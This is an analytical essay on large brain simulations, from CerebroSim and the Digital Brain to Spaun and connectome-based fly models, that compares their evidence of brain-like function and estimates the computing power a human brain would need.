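In September 2026, Guangnan Feng (not the Jianfeng Feng of the Digital Brain) and colleagues at Sun Yat-sen University presented a simulation with 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses. Their program, CerebroSim, ran on 18,432 nodes of LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen whose chief designer, Yutong Lu, is a coauthor. The synapses were fixed, so the program could regenerate them when needed instead of storing them.

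| | Cerebellum on K | Digital Brain | CerebroSim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 68 billion | 86 billion | 86 billion |
| Connections | about 5.8 trillion (estimate) | 23.9 trillion, reported as 47.8 trillion synapses | 100 trillion |
| Connections per neuron | about 85 | about 280 | about 1,160 |
| Wiring | known anatomy of the cerebellum | scans of one man, cat cortex | brain scans, model of a cortical circuit |
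| Slowdown factor | 416 | 65 to 119 | not stated |

CerebroSim has four times as many connections as the Digital Brain, and 31 to 56% of the number in a human brain by the better-supported counts. Both networks were built in much the same way, using grey matter to set the number of neurons in each voxel and diffusion imaging to set the connection probabilities. Feng and colleagues divided the cortex into 18,432 voxels, the same as the number of nodes they used. They don't explain the match, but the layout of the machine probably influenced how finely they divided the brain.

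Unlike the Digital Brain, CerebroSim includes delays between neurons. The program uses these delays to continue the simulation while spikes that are not due for many time steps travel between processors. It also sends spikes only to the processors that need them, as NEST has done since 2018. Together these changes made it 59 to 262% faster than a version that sent every spike to every processor.

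The group left out plasticity because it thought there was too little biological evidence to set the learning rules for a whole brain. That is reasonable, but it means the network cannot learn.

The simulation's speed is unclear. Feng and colleagues report computing times between 2,867 and 2,930 seconds as they enlarged the network and the machine together, but their text does not give the biological time these runs covered. The simulation ran around 2,900 times slower than real time if they covered one second, and around 290 times slower if they covered ten. The signal delays help estimate the length of a time step but not the number of steps. They average 76 steps and reach 354, which would be 7.6 and 35 milliseconds with the usual step of 0.1 milliseconds. With steps of 1 millisecond, the longest delay would be about a third of a second, far too long for a signal crossing a brain.

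There is little evidence that the network behaves like a brain. Feng and colleagues show two plots of spikes, one for a normal brain and one for epilepsy. The plots cover 5,638 neurons in four voxels of the somatosensory cortex, or about one neuron in 15 million. Feng and colleagues describe the normal activity as steady and evenly spread, and the epileptic activity as more irregular and clustered. But they don't compare either plot with recordings from patients or healthy people, or say what they changed in the model to produce epilepsy. A small network with the same cortical circuit might well produce similar plots, so the plots don't show any benefit from simulating the other 86 billion neurons.

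The group also acknowledges an "apparent mismatch" between the output of spiking simulations and fMRI signals. It expects better models of the link between neural activity and blood flow to resolve this. Such models may help, but the Digital Brain matched its resting scan only after a filter had adjusted its synapses to fit the measurements. There is no particular reason to expect a network with similar wiring to match a person's scan without such an adjustment.

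In their abstract, Feng and colleagues write that CerebroSim makes human-brain models "practical for mechanistic studies of brain disorders", and they hope to use it for virtual drug screening. Their measurements support only the narrower claim that the program runs efficiently on a very large machine. CerebroSim's point neurons have no ion channels for a drug to block, and the group has not yet shown that its simulated epilepsy resembles the disease.

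### The plan for JUPITER

Markus Diesmann's group in Jülich, which helped run the K simulation of 2013, plans to simulate 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on JUPITER, Europe's most powerful supercomputer. These numbers are meant to match the human cortex. The network would have about 5,000 synapses per neuron, many more than CerebroSim's.

Tangermann's news article *Scientists Preparing to Simulate Human Brain on Supercomputer* makes the work sound further along than it was, reporting that the team had shown such a network could be "scaled up and run on JUPITER". In the technical study behind the plan, Golosio and colleagues ran networks on up to 1,024 GPUs of a different machine, Leonardo in Italy. The largest network was randomly connected and had about 230 million neurons and 2.6 trillion synapses, roughly 1% of the planned neurons and 3% of the planned synapses.

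For larger networks, the group had four processes each build its share of the network as if all the other processes existed. This test shows whether the network would fit in memory and how long it would take to build, but not how fast the simulation would run, because no neurons fire. The group projected the figure of 20 billion neurons from these results. In November 2026, JUPITER was still among the world's five fastest supercomputers, according to Forschungszentrum Jülich's *JUPITER Remains Among the Five Fastest Supercomputers*, but the group does not seem to have published a completed run of the planned size.

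Diesmann told New Scientist, as quoted by Tangermann, that large networks "can do qualitatively different things than small ones". He has good reason to want full-size models, because shrinking a network distorts how its neurons' activity is coordinated. But the Digital Brain's scan signals hardly changed when the network grew from 200 million neurons to billions, so fMRI may be too coarse to detect the differences Diesmann has in mind. Recordings of individual neurons could detect them, but nobody can yet make such recordings across a whole human brain.

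In the same article, Thomas Nowotny of the University of Sussex distinguished simulations "of the size of a brain" from simulations of the brain, and said that researchers can make only the first. Nowotny himself helped develop the method of regenerating synapses that makes some large simulations possible. Both Chinese models are of the first kind. They have as many neurons as a human brain and a rough version of its long-distance wiring, but a random-number generator chose each neuron's partners.

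## Whether simulated brains do what brains do

In 2012, the year IBM simulated 530 billion neurons on Sequoia, a group led by Chris Eliasmith at the University of Waterloo in Canada presented Spaun (Semantic Pointer Architecture Unified Network), a model with only 2.5 million neurons. Spaun could recognise handwritten digits, remember lists and draw its answers with a simulated arm. IBM's cat-scale run had 640 times as many neurons, but nobody could test that network on a task.

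### Spaun's eight tasks

Eliasmith (2012), in *A Large-Scale Model of the Functioning Brain*, describes a network whose only input is a series of small images of characters, each shown for 150 milliseconds. Its only output is the movement of the arm. The letter A followed by a number tells Spaun which of eight tasks to do:

- copy a digit in the handwriting shown
- recognise a digit
- learn which of three choices pays best
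- repeat a list
- count
- answer questions about a list
- complete a pattern of symbols from examples
- solve number puzzles modelled on Raven's Progressive Matrices, an intelligence test

The same network does all eight, in any order, without anyone adjusting it in between.

Spaun's neurons are leaky integrate-and-fire point neurons, arranged in populations that stand for particular brain regions. The group calculated the strengths of nearly all their connections in advance, using a method called the Neural Engineering Framework. It treats the activity of a population as a code for a list of numbers, x:

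1. Each neuron gets a preferred direction e and a sensitivity α, and fires faster the more closely x points in that direction.
2. The designers choose a function f(x) that they want the next population to receive. A least-squares calculation then finds a decoding weight d_i for every neuron i, so that the firing rates a_i, multiplied by these weights, add up to nearly the right answer: f(x) ≈ Σ a_i(x) · d_i.
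3. The connection from neuron i to neuron j in the next population gets the strength w_ij = α_j · (e_j · d_i).

To remember the list 2, 7, for example, Spaun combines the code for each digit with a code for its position and adds the results:

memory = TWO ⊗ P1 + SEVEN ⊗ P2

The symbol ⊗ stands for convolution, which mixes two lists of numbers into a third of the same length. To recall the second digit, the network uses P2 to reverse the mixing. This gives a noisy version of SEVEN, which the network matches to the nearest digit it has stored. Every extra item adds noise, so Spaun makes more mistakes with longer lists of digits.

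Spaun scored 88% on the puzzles, compared with 89% for people. Its score includes an adjustment, apparently because people pick from eight answers while Spaun has to draw its own answer. The comparison covers only the simplest kind of puzzle, which accounts for 5 of the test's 36 puzzles. Spaun recognised 94% of handwritten digits. Eliasmith gives about 98% for people, though that figure comes from a study of a different set of digits.

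These scores show that spiking neurons can carry out the methods the designers chose. They are weaker evidence that people use the same methods, because the group worked out how to do each task before calculating the connections. Spaun's pattern of errors is more informative. Like people, it remembers the first and last items of a list best, and 17 of 22 human averages from a memory experiment fell within the range of 40 simulated participants. The group did not tune the model to match these data. The four parameters that control the timing of its responses come from measurements of how long neurotransmitters act.

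Spaun cannot learn a new task, and its connections change only when it is finding which choice brings the most reward. It represents little beyond the digits 0 to 9 and lacks many brain areas. Eliasmith's *How to Build a Brain* describes a later version that has 6.3 million neurons and can adapt when the mechanics of its arm change.

### What a large model is for

Eliasmith (2014), in *How to build large, multi-scale, functional brain models*, objected that the large models from IBM and the Human Brain Project did not perceive, move or think in any interesting way, which made them hard to compare with much of what psychologists and neuroscientists know about brains. By that standard, neuron count is a poor measure of progress, because a network can grow a thousandfold without doing anything new. Researchers learned more about the computer than about the brain from the K computer run, and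 *Why build a virtual brain?* examines the idea that this is true of large brain simulations in general.

*The scientific case for brain simulations* (Einevoll, Destexhe and colleagues, 2019), by ten researchers from the Human Brain Project including Markus Diesmann, argues for large simulations and compares a simulation program to calculus. Newton needed calculus to work out the orbits his law of gravitation predicted, but it was not part of the law. Similarly, a program like NEST should work out the consequences of any hypothesis about how neurons connect, including wrong ones. The researchers would judge the resulting models by how well they predict measurements, from single spikes to the electrical signals that electrodes pick up on the scalp.

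This is a good defence of the software, and of models built to answer a particular question. Bossard, Bekri and Destexhe (2026), in *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics*, likewise argue that a model's adequacy depends on the quantity it is meant to explain. A model of brain rhythms doesn't have to recognise digits. But the defence does not support the claim that a computer matches a cat's brainpower, because that claim is about what the network can do.

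### A fly's wiring, tested in flies

Eliasmith's group designed the wiring of its model, while Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), at the University of California, Berkeley, and other institutions, took theirs from an electron microscope map of an adult fruit fly's brain. *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* describes their model of 127,400 of the roughly 140,000 neurons in that map, again as leaky integrate-and-fire point neurons.

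The map supplies the number of synapses between each pair of neurons. Software that identifies each neuron's neurotransmitter from the images decides whether its synapses excite or inhibit. The strength of a connection is then

strength = ± 0.275 millivolts × number of synapses

The 0.275 is the only number the group was free to adjust. The other values, such as the threshold of 7 millivolts above rest, came from earlier experiments and models. Because the input takes time to charge the membrane, one spike at one synapse raises the voltage by at most about 0.04 millivolts. A neuron at rest therefore needs spikes at about 160 excitatory synapses at once to fire.

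To simulate the taste of sugar, the researchers made the fly's sugar-sensing neurons fire and followed the activity through the network. It reached MN9, a motor neuron that helps extend the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube. They then shuffled the connection strengths at random, keeping the neurons and the overall distribution of strengths the same. Sugar activated MN9 in all 100 simulations with the correct wiring, but in only 1 of 100 with shuffled wiring. Of the experiments on these models, this one most cleanly separates the effect of wiring from that of size, because the two kinds of network differ only in which neurons connect strongly to which.

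Shiu and colleagues also tested the model against living flies. They used flies genetically modified so that light could switch on one type of neuron at a time, and watched whether the proboscis extended.

| | Proboscis extended | Did not extend |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicted extension | 10 types | 1 type |
| Model predicted none | 4 types | 91 types |

The model was right for 101 of the 106 types, or 95%. But most types have no effect on the proboscis, so predicting "no" every time would have scored 87%. The model's more impressive result was finding 10 of the 14 types that do affect it, with one false alarm. Across all 164 predictions that the group could test, 91% were correct, or 84% if this experiment is excluded.

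Some of the correct predictions were surprising. Earlier work had suggested that activity in one class of taste neurons, which respond to low levels of salt, attracts flies. The model predicted that these neurons would suppress feeding unless the sugar was strong, and experiments on real flies confirmed both parts of the prediction. In a separate circuit, which makes the fly clean its antennae, the model correctly predicted that one group of touch neurons would barely activate a particular cell, even though they connect to it directly.

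These tests cover a small part of what the brain does. Even the strongest sugar signal activated 455 neurons, or 0.4% of the model. The others stayed silent because no neuron in the model fires without input. Many neurons in a real brain do fire without input, and an inhibitory neuron can have an effect by quieting them. The model misses these effects and also poorly simulates neurons that release neuromodulators. Shiu and colleagues do not expect its exact firing rates to be accurate.

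### Eon's fly and what moves its body

In March 2026, Eon Systems, a San Francisco company that wants to emulate human brains, released a video of this brain model connected to a virtual body. The fly walks towards food, stops to clean dust off its antennae, and eats. In an announcement reproduced in Human Progress' *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload*, co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross attributed the behaviours to "the emulated brain's own circuit dynamics". Michael Andregg, the chief executive, wrote that the company had uploaded a fruit fly.

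The company's technical account is much more modest. According to Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), the program repeats four steps:

1. An event in the virtual world, such as a leg touching sugar, activates the matching sensory neurons.
2. The brain model runs for 15 milliseconds.
3. The program reads the activity of a few descending neurons, which in a real fly carry signals from the brain towards the body, and converts it into simple commands such as a walking speed or a turn.
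4. Separate controllers, already trained to imitate real flies, turn the commands into joint movements. The body moves, which changes what the fly senses.

A real fly has more than a thousand descending neurons. Eon Systems' engineers used only a few and chose by hand how strongly each one affects the body. The video shows activity in the visual system, but Eon calls this "decorative" because it has little influence on the simulated fly's behaviour. The simulation largely lacks plasticity, learning and internal states such as hunger.

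The brain model therefore chooses between behaviours, but it does not work out how to perform them. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, a critical essay, points out that a real fly uses about 15,000 neurons in its nerve cord to coordinate its legs, and that Eon simulated none of them. A short script with rules such as "if dust, groom" could replace the whole brain model and produce much the same video. The brain model's choices still have meaning, because the route from touch neurons to grooming follows the real wiring and agrees with experiments. But the video adds hardly any evidence to what Shiu and colleagues had already published.

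Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* reports that Kenneth Hayworth, an adviser to Eon, had urged the company not to say it had uploaded a fly unless it had very good evidence. Philip Shiu, who led the 2024 study and is now Eon's head of engineering, conceded in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* that the simulation was not "a full blown copy of a fly". He preferred to call it a digital twin or an embodied model.

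### A worm's brain in a fly's body

Bing Brunton's group at the University of Washington responded to Eon with a deliberately absurd model in *The digital sphinx* (Brunton, Abe and colleagues, 2026). They connected a virtual fly body to the wiring of a roundworm, which has 302 neurons and no legs. They fed signals from the fly's joints into the worm's sensory neurons at random, then trained an artificial neural network to turn the activity of the worm's motor neurons into leg movements that matched those of real flies.

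The result walked very realistically. All the learning happened in the added network, and Brunton and colleagues argue that a randomly connected network could have replaced the worm's wiring. Janelia's *Artificial intelligence brings a virtual fly to life* describes an earlier virtual fly that walks and flies under the control of a trained network, with no brain map.

The worm model shows that lifelike movement is very weak evidence that the simulated brain is right. It does not prove that Eon's brain model is useless, because Eon connected its model to the body through neurons with known roles in real flies, while Brunton's group made its sensory connections at random. Benjamin Cowley of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory told The Transmitter that such projects should check whether a randomly connected network produces the same behaviour. Shiu's group had done a similar check on the brain model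 alone, by shuffling its connection strengths, but Eon reports no such check for the fly with a body.

### Behaviour without a brain's architecture

AI models are a much larger example of behaviour without a simulated brain. In 2026 they perform many skilled human tasks, including writing and programming, yet their units emit no spikes and their connections copy no animal's wiring. Max Schons, who led the *State of Brain Emulation* project, told the Allen Institute that reproducing a behaviour is different from "replicating the very architecture that gave rise to the behavior". In that interview he called language models brain simulators in a sense, because they reproduce some human behaviour. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, he says they are not brain simulators, because their architecture differs, and compares them to aeroplanes, which fly without feathers or flapping wings. He uses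 the word "simulator" inconsistently, but he draws the same distinction in both places. This distinction matters most in new situations. Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a language model trained on someone's diary, which could imitate the writer's style but would probably produce a made-up answer about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary. An accurate emulation of the writer's brain would have the memory if the writer did, and lack it if the writer didn't.

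### Does this count against the demand for detail?

The table compares where each model's connections came from with the evidence that it does something.

| Model | Neurons | Source of the connections | Evidence of function |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM's cat cortex | 1.6 billion | random, following average cat wiring | realistic spread of activity, no tasks |
| Spaun | 2.5 million | calculated for chosen operations | eight tasks, some scored against people |
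| Fly brain | 127,400 | map of a real fly | 91% of 164 predictions correct |
| Worm brain in a fly's body | 302 | map of a real worm | realistic walking, learned by an added network |

IBM's simulation had about 12,500 times as many neurons as the fly model, and the human-size runs had several hundred thousand times as many. There is still better evidence that the fly model works like a real brain than there is for any of the larger simulations, because its builders measured which neurons connect and then tested the model's predictions in living animals.

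All the models except the worm model use simple spiking neurons of the kind Henry Markram ridiculed in 2009. The fly model's success suggests that a network can do some brain-like things without simulating neurons' branches and ion channels. Its known failures also seem to come from the lack of other biology, such as neuromodulators and the background firing of resting neurons.

Spaun allows a more direct test. According to *BioSpaun* (2016), Markram had dismissed it, saying "It's not a brain model". Eliasmith's group responded by putting detailed multi-compartment neurons, of the type used in Markram's own project, into parts of Spaun's cortex. *BioSpaun* reports that this did not harm its performance. So Spaun could do its tasks with or without the extra detail.

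A weaker form of Markram's position still holds, because studies of drugs that act on ion channels need models that include those channels. *BioSpaun* similarly argues that added detail lets researchers test hypotheses they could not express in the simpler version. *Explanatory completeness and idealization in large brain simulations* (Miłkowski, 2015) compares Blue Brain with Spaun and concludes that an explanatory model should contain only the details that causally matter to what it explains. Simple neuron models may be enough to explain how a fly starts to eat but not to explain epilepsy.

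Einevoll and colleagues note that point neurons closely reproduce the spikes that a single real neuron fires when an experimenter injects current into it. This is direct evidence for the simple equation, but it doesn't test what the neuron's branches do with thousands of synaptic inputs scattered across them.

### From flies to mammals

Starting to feed and cleaning the antennae are good cases for a model of this kind because both are largely innate and the signal passes through few neurons between the senses and the muscles. Researchers can also find the same types of neuron in different flies, so they can test a prediction from one fly's map in others.

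Mammals offer few of these advantages. Nobody has mapped the wiring of a whole mouse brain, which has about 500 times as many neurons as a fly's. Much of what a mammal does also depends on learning. The fly model estimates the strength of a connection by counting its synapses, and nobody knows how well that would work for learned connections in the cortex.

The worm has a smaller brain than the fly, and researchers have had its wiring diagram for decades, but Shiu and colleagues cite recent experiments in which the diagram did not predict well how activity spreads from neuron to neuron. One reason is that worm neurons also communicate by releasing chemicals outside synapses. The fly result therefore shows that wiring and simple model neurons can be enough for some circuits, but not that they are enough for brains in general.

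One study of a mammal reached a similar conclusion about size. Joglekar, Chariker and colleagues (2019), in *A case study in the functional consequences of scaling the sizes*, started with a model of monkey visual cortex that has as many neurons as the real tissue, and gradually removed neurons. The model broke down when they changed nothing else. But after fairly small adjustments to the strengths of the synapses, models 10 to 20 times smaller fired at normal average rates and responded selectively to the angle of a line, a basic function of this area. Some aspects of their activity remained abnormal, and detecting a line's angle is only an early step in seeing. Nobody has shown that memory or decision-making in a mammal would survive the same reduction.

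## How much computing power the runs imply a brain needs

There are two ways to estimate a brain's computing power from these simulations. One is to count the operations that a model's equations require, which gives about 10^16 operations per second for simple neurons. The other is to take a machine that ran part of a brain slowly and work out how powerful a machine would have to be to run a whole brain in real time, which gives from about 10^18 to more than 10^21 operations per second.

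### Counting the operations

A network of point neurons needs this many operations per second to run in real time:

N × U × a + S × F × b

N is the number of neurons, U is how many times per second the program updates each one, and a is the number of operations per update. S is the number of synapses, F is the average number of spikes per neuron per second, and b is the number of operations needed to deliver one spike at one synapse. The formula has the same two parts as the one for running time, but it includes only arithmetic, not time spent waiting.

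Simulating a brain of 86 billion neurons and 10^14 synapses in real time, at the usual time step of 0.1 milliseconds, requires updating each neuron 10,000 times per second. Each update took about 10 operations in the program that ran on the K computer, so the neurons need 8.6 × 10^15 operations per second. If they fire 4.4 times per second, as they did on K, and delivering a spike through a synapse takes two operations, the synapses add 8.8 × 10^14, for a total of about 10^16 operations per second.

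Other reasonable choices change the answer a great deal.

| Assumptions | Neuron updates | Spike deliveries | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 ms steps, 5 operations per update, 1 spike per second, 1 operation per delivery | 4.3 × 10^14 | 1 × 10^14 | 5 × 10^14 |
| 0.1 ms steps, 10 operations per update, 4.4 spikes per second, 2 operations per delivery | 8.6 × 10^15 | 8.8 × 10^14 | 1 × 10^16 |
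| The same, with a learning rule that takes 100 operations per delivery | 8.6 × 10^15 | 4.4 × 10^16 | 5 × 10^16 |
| The same, with learning and 10^15 synapses | 8.6 × 10^15 | 4.4 × 10^17 | 4 × 10^17 |

The total in the bottom row is more than 800 times the total in the top row, although all four rows are for a human-size network of the simplest neurons. Much of the gap between the top two rows comes from the time step, which is the programmer's choice rather than a property of brains.

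The formula also assumes that a synapse needs no computation until a spike arrives. Zanichelli and colleagues note that many programs instead update every synapse at every step. With 10^14 synapses, 10,000 steps per second and two operations per step, that takes 2 × 10^18 operations per second, about 200 times the total in the second row. They estimate that handling synapses only when spikes arrive reduces the computation needed to simulate a whole brain by a few orders of magnitude, though the reduction is smaller in densely connected networks that fire often.

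Memory is easier to estimate. At four bytes per synapse, as on SpiNNaker, 10^14 synapses need 400 terabytes. At IBM's 16 bytes they need 1.6 petabytes, and at the 96 bytes per synapse that the K run used in total, 9.6 petabytes. Regenerating the synapses saves less memory at this size than one might hope, because the program still needs an index of which neurons have targets where. Feng and colleagues report that CerebroSim, the simulation with 100 trillion regenerated synapses, needs at least 4,608 nodes of its supercomputer to fit in memory. Those nodes have about 2.7 petabytes in total.

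### Scaling up from a run

The second method multiplies and divides three numbers:

FLOP/s for a whole brain in real time = FLOP/s of the machine × slowdown factor ÷ fraction of a brain simulated

Modha gives the numbers for IBM's cat-scale work in his announcement. The machine provided 0.5 PFlop/s and 144 terabytes, and the network was 4.5% of a human cortex and ran 83 times slower than real time. The formula then gives

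0.5 × 10^15 × 83 ÷ 0.045 ≈ 9 × 10^17

or about one exaflop per second. Dividing the memory by 0.045 gives 3.2 petabytes. Modha concluded that a human-scale simulation would probably need 4 petabytes, and over one exaflop per second to run in real time. But 83 was the slowdown for each spike per second that the average neuron fired. With the range he gave for the whole simulation, 100 to 1,000, the same calculation gives 10^18 to 10^19.

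The announcement of the K computer's 2013 run put the simulated share of the brain at 1%. Igarashi, Yamaura and Yamazaki (2019), in *Large-Scale Simulation of a Layered Cortical Sheet of Spiking Network Model*, expected exascale machines to be about 100 times as powerful as K, which puts K at about 10^16 FLOP/s. Together with the run's slowdown of 2,400, these figures imply that a whole brain in real time needs 2.4 × 10^21 FLOP/s. This is 2,600 times the figure from IBM's run, although the two networks were similar in size and used similar neurons.

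Wang and Aimone estimate that Fudan University's Digital Brain ran on hardware with about a tenth of the computing power of an exascale machine. The simulation ran 65 times slower than real time and had a reported 47.8 trillion synapses, about half of 10^14. Scaling it to 10^14 synapses in real time gives an estimate of 0.1 × 10^18 × 65 × 2, or about 10^19 floating-point operations per second.

| Run | Machine (PFlop/s) | Slowdown factor | Share of a brain, as reported | Implied FLOP/s | Implied FLOP/s for 10^14 synapses |
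|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM's cat cortex, 2009 | 0.5 | 83 | 4.5% of the cortex | 9 × 10^17 | 5 × 10^17 |
| Random network on K, 2013 | 10 | 2,400 | 1% of the brain | 2.4 × 10^21 | 2.3 × 10^20 |
| Sheet of cortex on K, 2019 | 10 | 322 | 38% of the cortex's neurons | 8 × 10^18 | 1.3 × 10^19 |
| Digital Brain | 100 | 65 | 48% of the synapses | 1.4 × 10^19 | 2.7 × 10^19 |

Wang and Aimone drew a more hopeful conclusion from the Digital Brain, which simulated a tenth of the brain's synapses on a tenth of an exascale machine. They wrote that today's largest machines are therefore "in the ballpark" of what it takes to model every synapse. That is fair if the simulation is allowed to run 65 times slower than a brain. Matching a brain's speed would take about 65 exascale machines, by their figures.

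### Why the estimates disagree

The estimates disagree partly because they assume different numbers of synapses in a brain. The K network is 1% of a brain only if a brain has 10^15 synapses. The last column of the table assumes 10^14 for every run, which lowers the K estimate tenfold and raises the Digital Brain estimate, because that model's 47.8 trillion synapses appear to be 23.9 trillion connections counted twice.

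Firing rates affect these estimates less than proportionally, because running time usually grows more slowly than the firing rate. The Digital Brain took less than twice as long when its neurons fired more than four times as often. IBM's figure of 83 assumes one spike per second. At K's 4.4 spikes per second, IBM's estimate would rise to 2 × 10^18 if running time grew in proportion to firing, so the actual increase would probably be smaller.

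The software and the wiring make a bigger difference to the estimate. The sheet of cortex and the random network both ran on the K computer, but the sheet, whose connections are mostly local, gives an estimate about an eighteenth as large. Better software alone later made the simulation of an unchanged network run more than five times faster on another supercomputer, JUQUEEN.

The largest error comes from using a machine's peak speed. On a generous count of 100 operations per spike delivery, the program on K performed about 5 × 10^15 useful operations in 2,482 seconds. That is 2 TFlop/s, or 0.02% of the machine's peak. Scaling up the useful operations instead of the peak implies about 5 × 10^16 FLOP/s for 10^14 synapses. This agrees with the table of operation counts because it is the same calculation with the K run's numbers.

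CerebroSim is the best-documented case, because Feng and colleagues report the speed their program sustained. It reached 24.44 PFlop/s on 18,432 nodes of the LineShine supercomputer, each with a peak of 120.6 TFlop/s. That is about 1% of the nodes' combined peak of 2.2 exaflops. LineShine sustained 2.198 exaflops on Linpack, the standard test for ranking supercomputers, according to Xinhua's *China's LineShine tops supercomputer ranking with all-CPU architecture* (2026). If the test used all 22,680 nodes, that is about 80% of peak. Linpack solves a large system of equations in which the processors can work through long, orderly blocks of numbers, whereas processing a spike may require data about a synapse stored anywhere in memory.

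Even the sustained figure evidently includes many more operations than the model's equations require. CerebroSim ran for about 2,900 seconds, so it performed about 7 × 10^19 operations. If it had needed only the 10^16 operations per simulated second from the formula, the run would have covered about two hours of biological time and finished faster than real time, which the group would surely have mentioned. Feng and colleagues do not break down the total, and without the biological time nobody can convert it into an estimate for a brain. The estimate would be 7 × 10^19 sustained FLOP/s if the run covered one second of biological time and 7 × 10^18 if it covered ten.

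Changes in hardware can also inflate an estimate based on peak speed, even if the simulated network stays the same. Zanichelli and colleagues report that peak processing speed has grown about threefold every two years, while the rate at which processors can read memory has grown 1.6-fold and the speed of the links between chips 1.4-fold. Over ten years, that makes processors about 240 times faster, memory 10 times faster and links 5 times faster. Brain simulations mostly wait for memory and messages, so the same network leaves more of the processors idle on a newer machine, and peak speed includes that idle capacity.

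Counting spike deliveries avoids some of these problems. Anders Sandberg's *Energetics of the brain and AI* (2016) mentions a proposal by the research group AI Impacts to use a measure from computer science called traversed edges per second (TEPS), the rate at which a machine can follow the links in a network. AI Impacts estimates that a human brain performs around 10^14 TEPS. Following a link is much like delivering a spike at a synapse, so the TEPS of the runs can be roughly estimated too.

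| Run | Spike deliveries per simulated second | Time for one simulated second | Deliveries per second of computer time | Share of 10^14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM's cat cortex, at one spike per neuron | 8.9 × 10^12 | 83 seconds | 1.1 × 10^11 | 0.1% |
| NEST on K, 2014 paper | 5 × 10^13 | 2,482 seconds | 2 × 10^10 | 0.02% |
| Digital Brain, at 7 spikes per second | 1.7 × 10^14 | 65 seconds | 2.6 × 10^12 | 3% |

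The K computer had about 20 times the peak FLOP/s of IBM's machine but delivered a fifth as many spikes per second, so peak FLOP/s did not predict which machine would deliver more.

### Whether a run sets an upper limit

People sometimes treat a brain-size simulation as proof that a brain needs no more computing power than the machine had, after allowing for the slowdown. The argument has two premises:

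1. A machine with a certain number of FLOP/s can run a network with as many neurons and synapses as a brain, in real time.
2. That network can do what the brain does.

The first premise is partly sound. A machine cannot perform more operations than its peak speed allows, so peak speed multiplied by running time is an upper limit on the operations in a run. But most of the runs covered only part of a brain, and the formula works only if computation grows in proportion to the size of the network. It can grow faster, as it did on the K computer, where every processor thread checked the spikes of every neuron.

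Converting a slowdown into FLOP/s is riskier still, because the formula assumes that if one machine runs 65 times too slowly, 65 of them together would run in real time. Feng and colleagues tested something like this by running networks of fixed size on more and more nodes. Their half-size brain ran at 93% efficiency on 9,216 nodes but at only 71% on 18,432, because each node had too little calculation left to cover the time it spent exchanging spikes. Nobody has shown that a human-size network would speed up by another factor of 65 or more, so a supercomputer with all the FLOP/s in the estimate could still run slower than real time.

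The second premise has little support. The closest thing to a test is a visual task that Lu and colleagues gave the Digital Brain. They fed it a real person's brain signal instead of the pictures, and the picture ratings predicted from its activity correlated at 0.575 with that person's ratings. This is weak evidence that the simulation can judge pictures itself. Neither the Digital Brain nor CerebroSim can learn, and both are wired largely at random.

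A program takes about the same time to deliver a spike whether or not the synapse is in the right place. So if the correct wiring of a human brain were known, a network of point neurons with that wiring should need about as much arithmetic as a random network with the same number of synapses and the same activity. It might even run faster, because real wiring has many local connections. But it would need more memory than some of the runs used, because the program would have to store the wiring and the learned synapse strengths instead of regenerating them.

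The failure of today's networks to do anything clever therefore isn't evidence that they have too little computing power. They may have the wrong connections, or point neurons may leave out something the brain uses, and the results of the runs are consistent with either explanation.

### Whether a run sets a lower limit

The opposite argument appeared in some coverage of the K run, which took 40 minutes of supercomputer time for one second of activity as a measure of the brain's lead over computers. It also needs two premises:

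1. No other program could have run the network much faster on that machine.
2. Nothing much simpler than the network could do what the brain does.

Software engineers have refuted the first premise several times. K could have done the arithmetic for its network in real time at peak speed. Izhikevich's human-size simulation of 2005 is an even clearer case. Its 27 processors ran at 3 gigahertz for 50 days, or about 3.5 × 10^17 clock cycles, to simulate one second of activity in almost 10^15 synapses. Scaled to 10^14 synapses, that is 3.5 × 10^16 cycles. At one operation per cycle, this is less than a six-thousandth of the corresponding figure for K. Differences between the two networks explain only a small part of that gap.

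FLOP/s may not even be the right thing to limit. TrueNorth runs a million spiking neurons in real time without any floating-point hardware.

Nobody knows how much of the brain's machinery its abilities depend on. In 2005 the futurist Ray Kurzweil distinguished the computation needed to emulate the brain from the computation needed to match its function, as *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) recounts. He assumed 10^16 synaptic events per second and 1,000 calculations for each, so emulation would take 10^19 calculations per second. But he thought 10^16 calculations per second would be enough to match the function of every brain region, because models of some regions needed far less computation than their neurons and synapses implied. The thousandfold saving was a bold extrapolation from the few regions that anyone had modelled. The distinction is sound, however, and a simulation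 that copies every neuron doesn't show how large the saving is.

The runs simulate point neurons, which leave out some of the biological details of real neurons. Simulating those details too would take more computing power, but it doesn't follow that a machine needs them to do what a brain does.

The runs support only a conditional conclusion. If a network of point neurons with about 10^14 synapses could match a human brain, given the right wiring, synaptic strengths and learning rule, then 10^16 to 10^17 operations per second would cover its arithmetic, and a few petabytes would hold its synapses. The largest supercomputers exceed both figures. To run in real time, the machine would also have to deliver about 4 × 10^14 spikes per second at K's firing rate, and the Digital Brain, even at its busiest, managed little more than 1% of that. If such a network could not match a brain, the runs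 set no upper limit on the computing power a brain needs, and they set no lower limit in either case.

### What more detail would cost

If point neurons are not enough, the computing power a brain needs depends on what detail has to be added. Zanichelli and colleagues give the computing power typically needed to simulate a single neuron, which can be multiplied by 86 billion, the approximate number of neurons in a human brain. The table leaves out synapses.

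| Model neuron | Operations per neuron per second | 86 billion neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Leaky integrate-and-fire | 4,000–40,000 | 3 × 10^14 to 3 × 10^15 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley, one compartment | about 300,000 to over 1 million | 3 × 10^16 to 10^17 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley, five compartments | about 1.5 million to over 5 million | 10^17 to 4 × 10^17 |
| 300 compartments, by the count for Blue Brain's type of neuron | 600 million | 5 × 10^19 |
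| Mouse cortex program on Fugaku, estimated from its speed | 26 billion | 2 × 10^21 |

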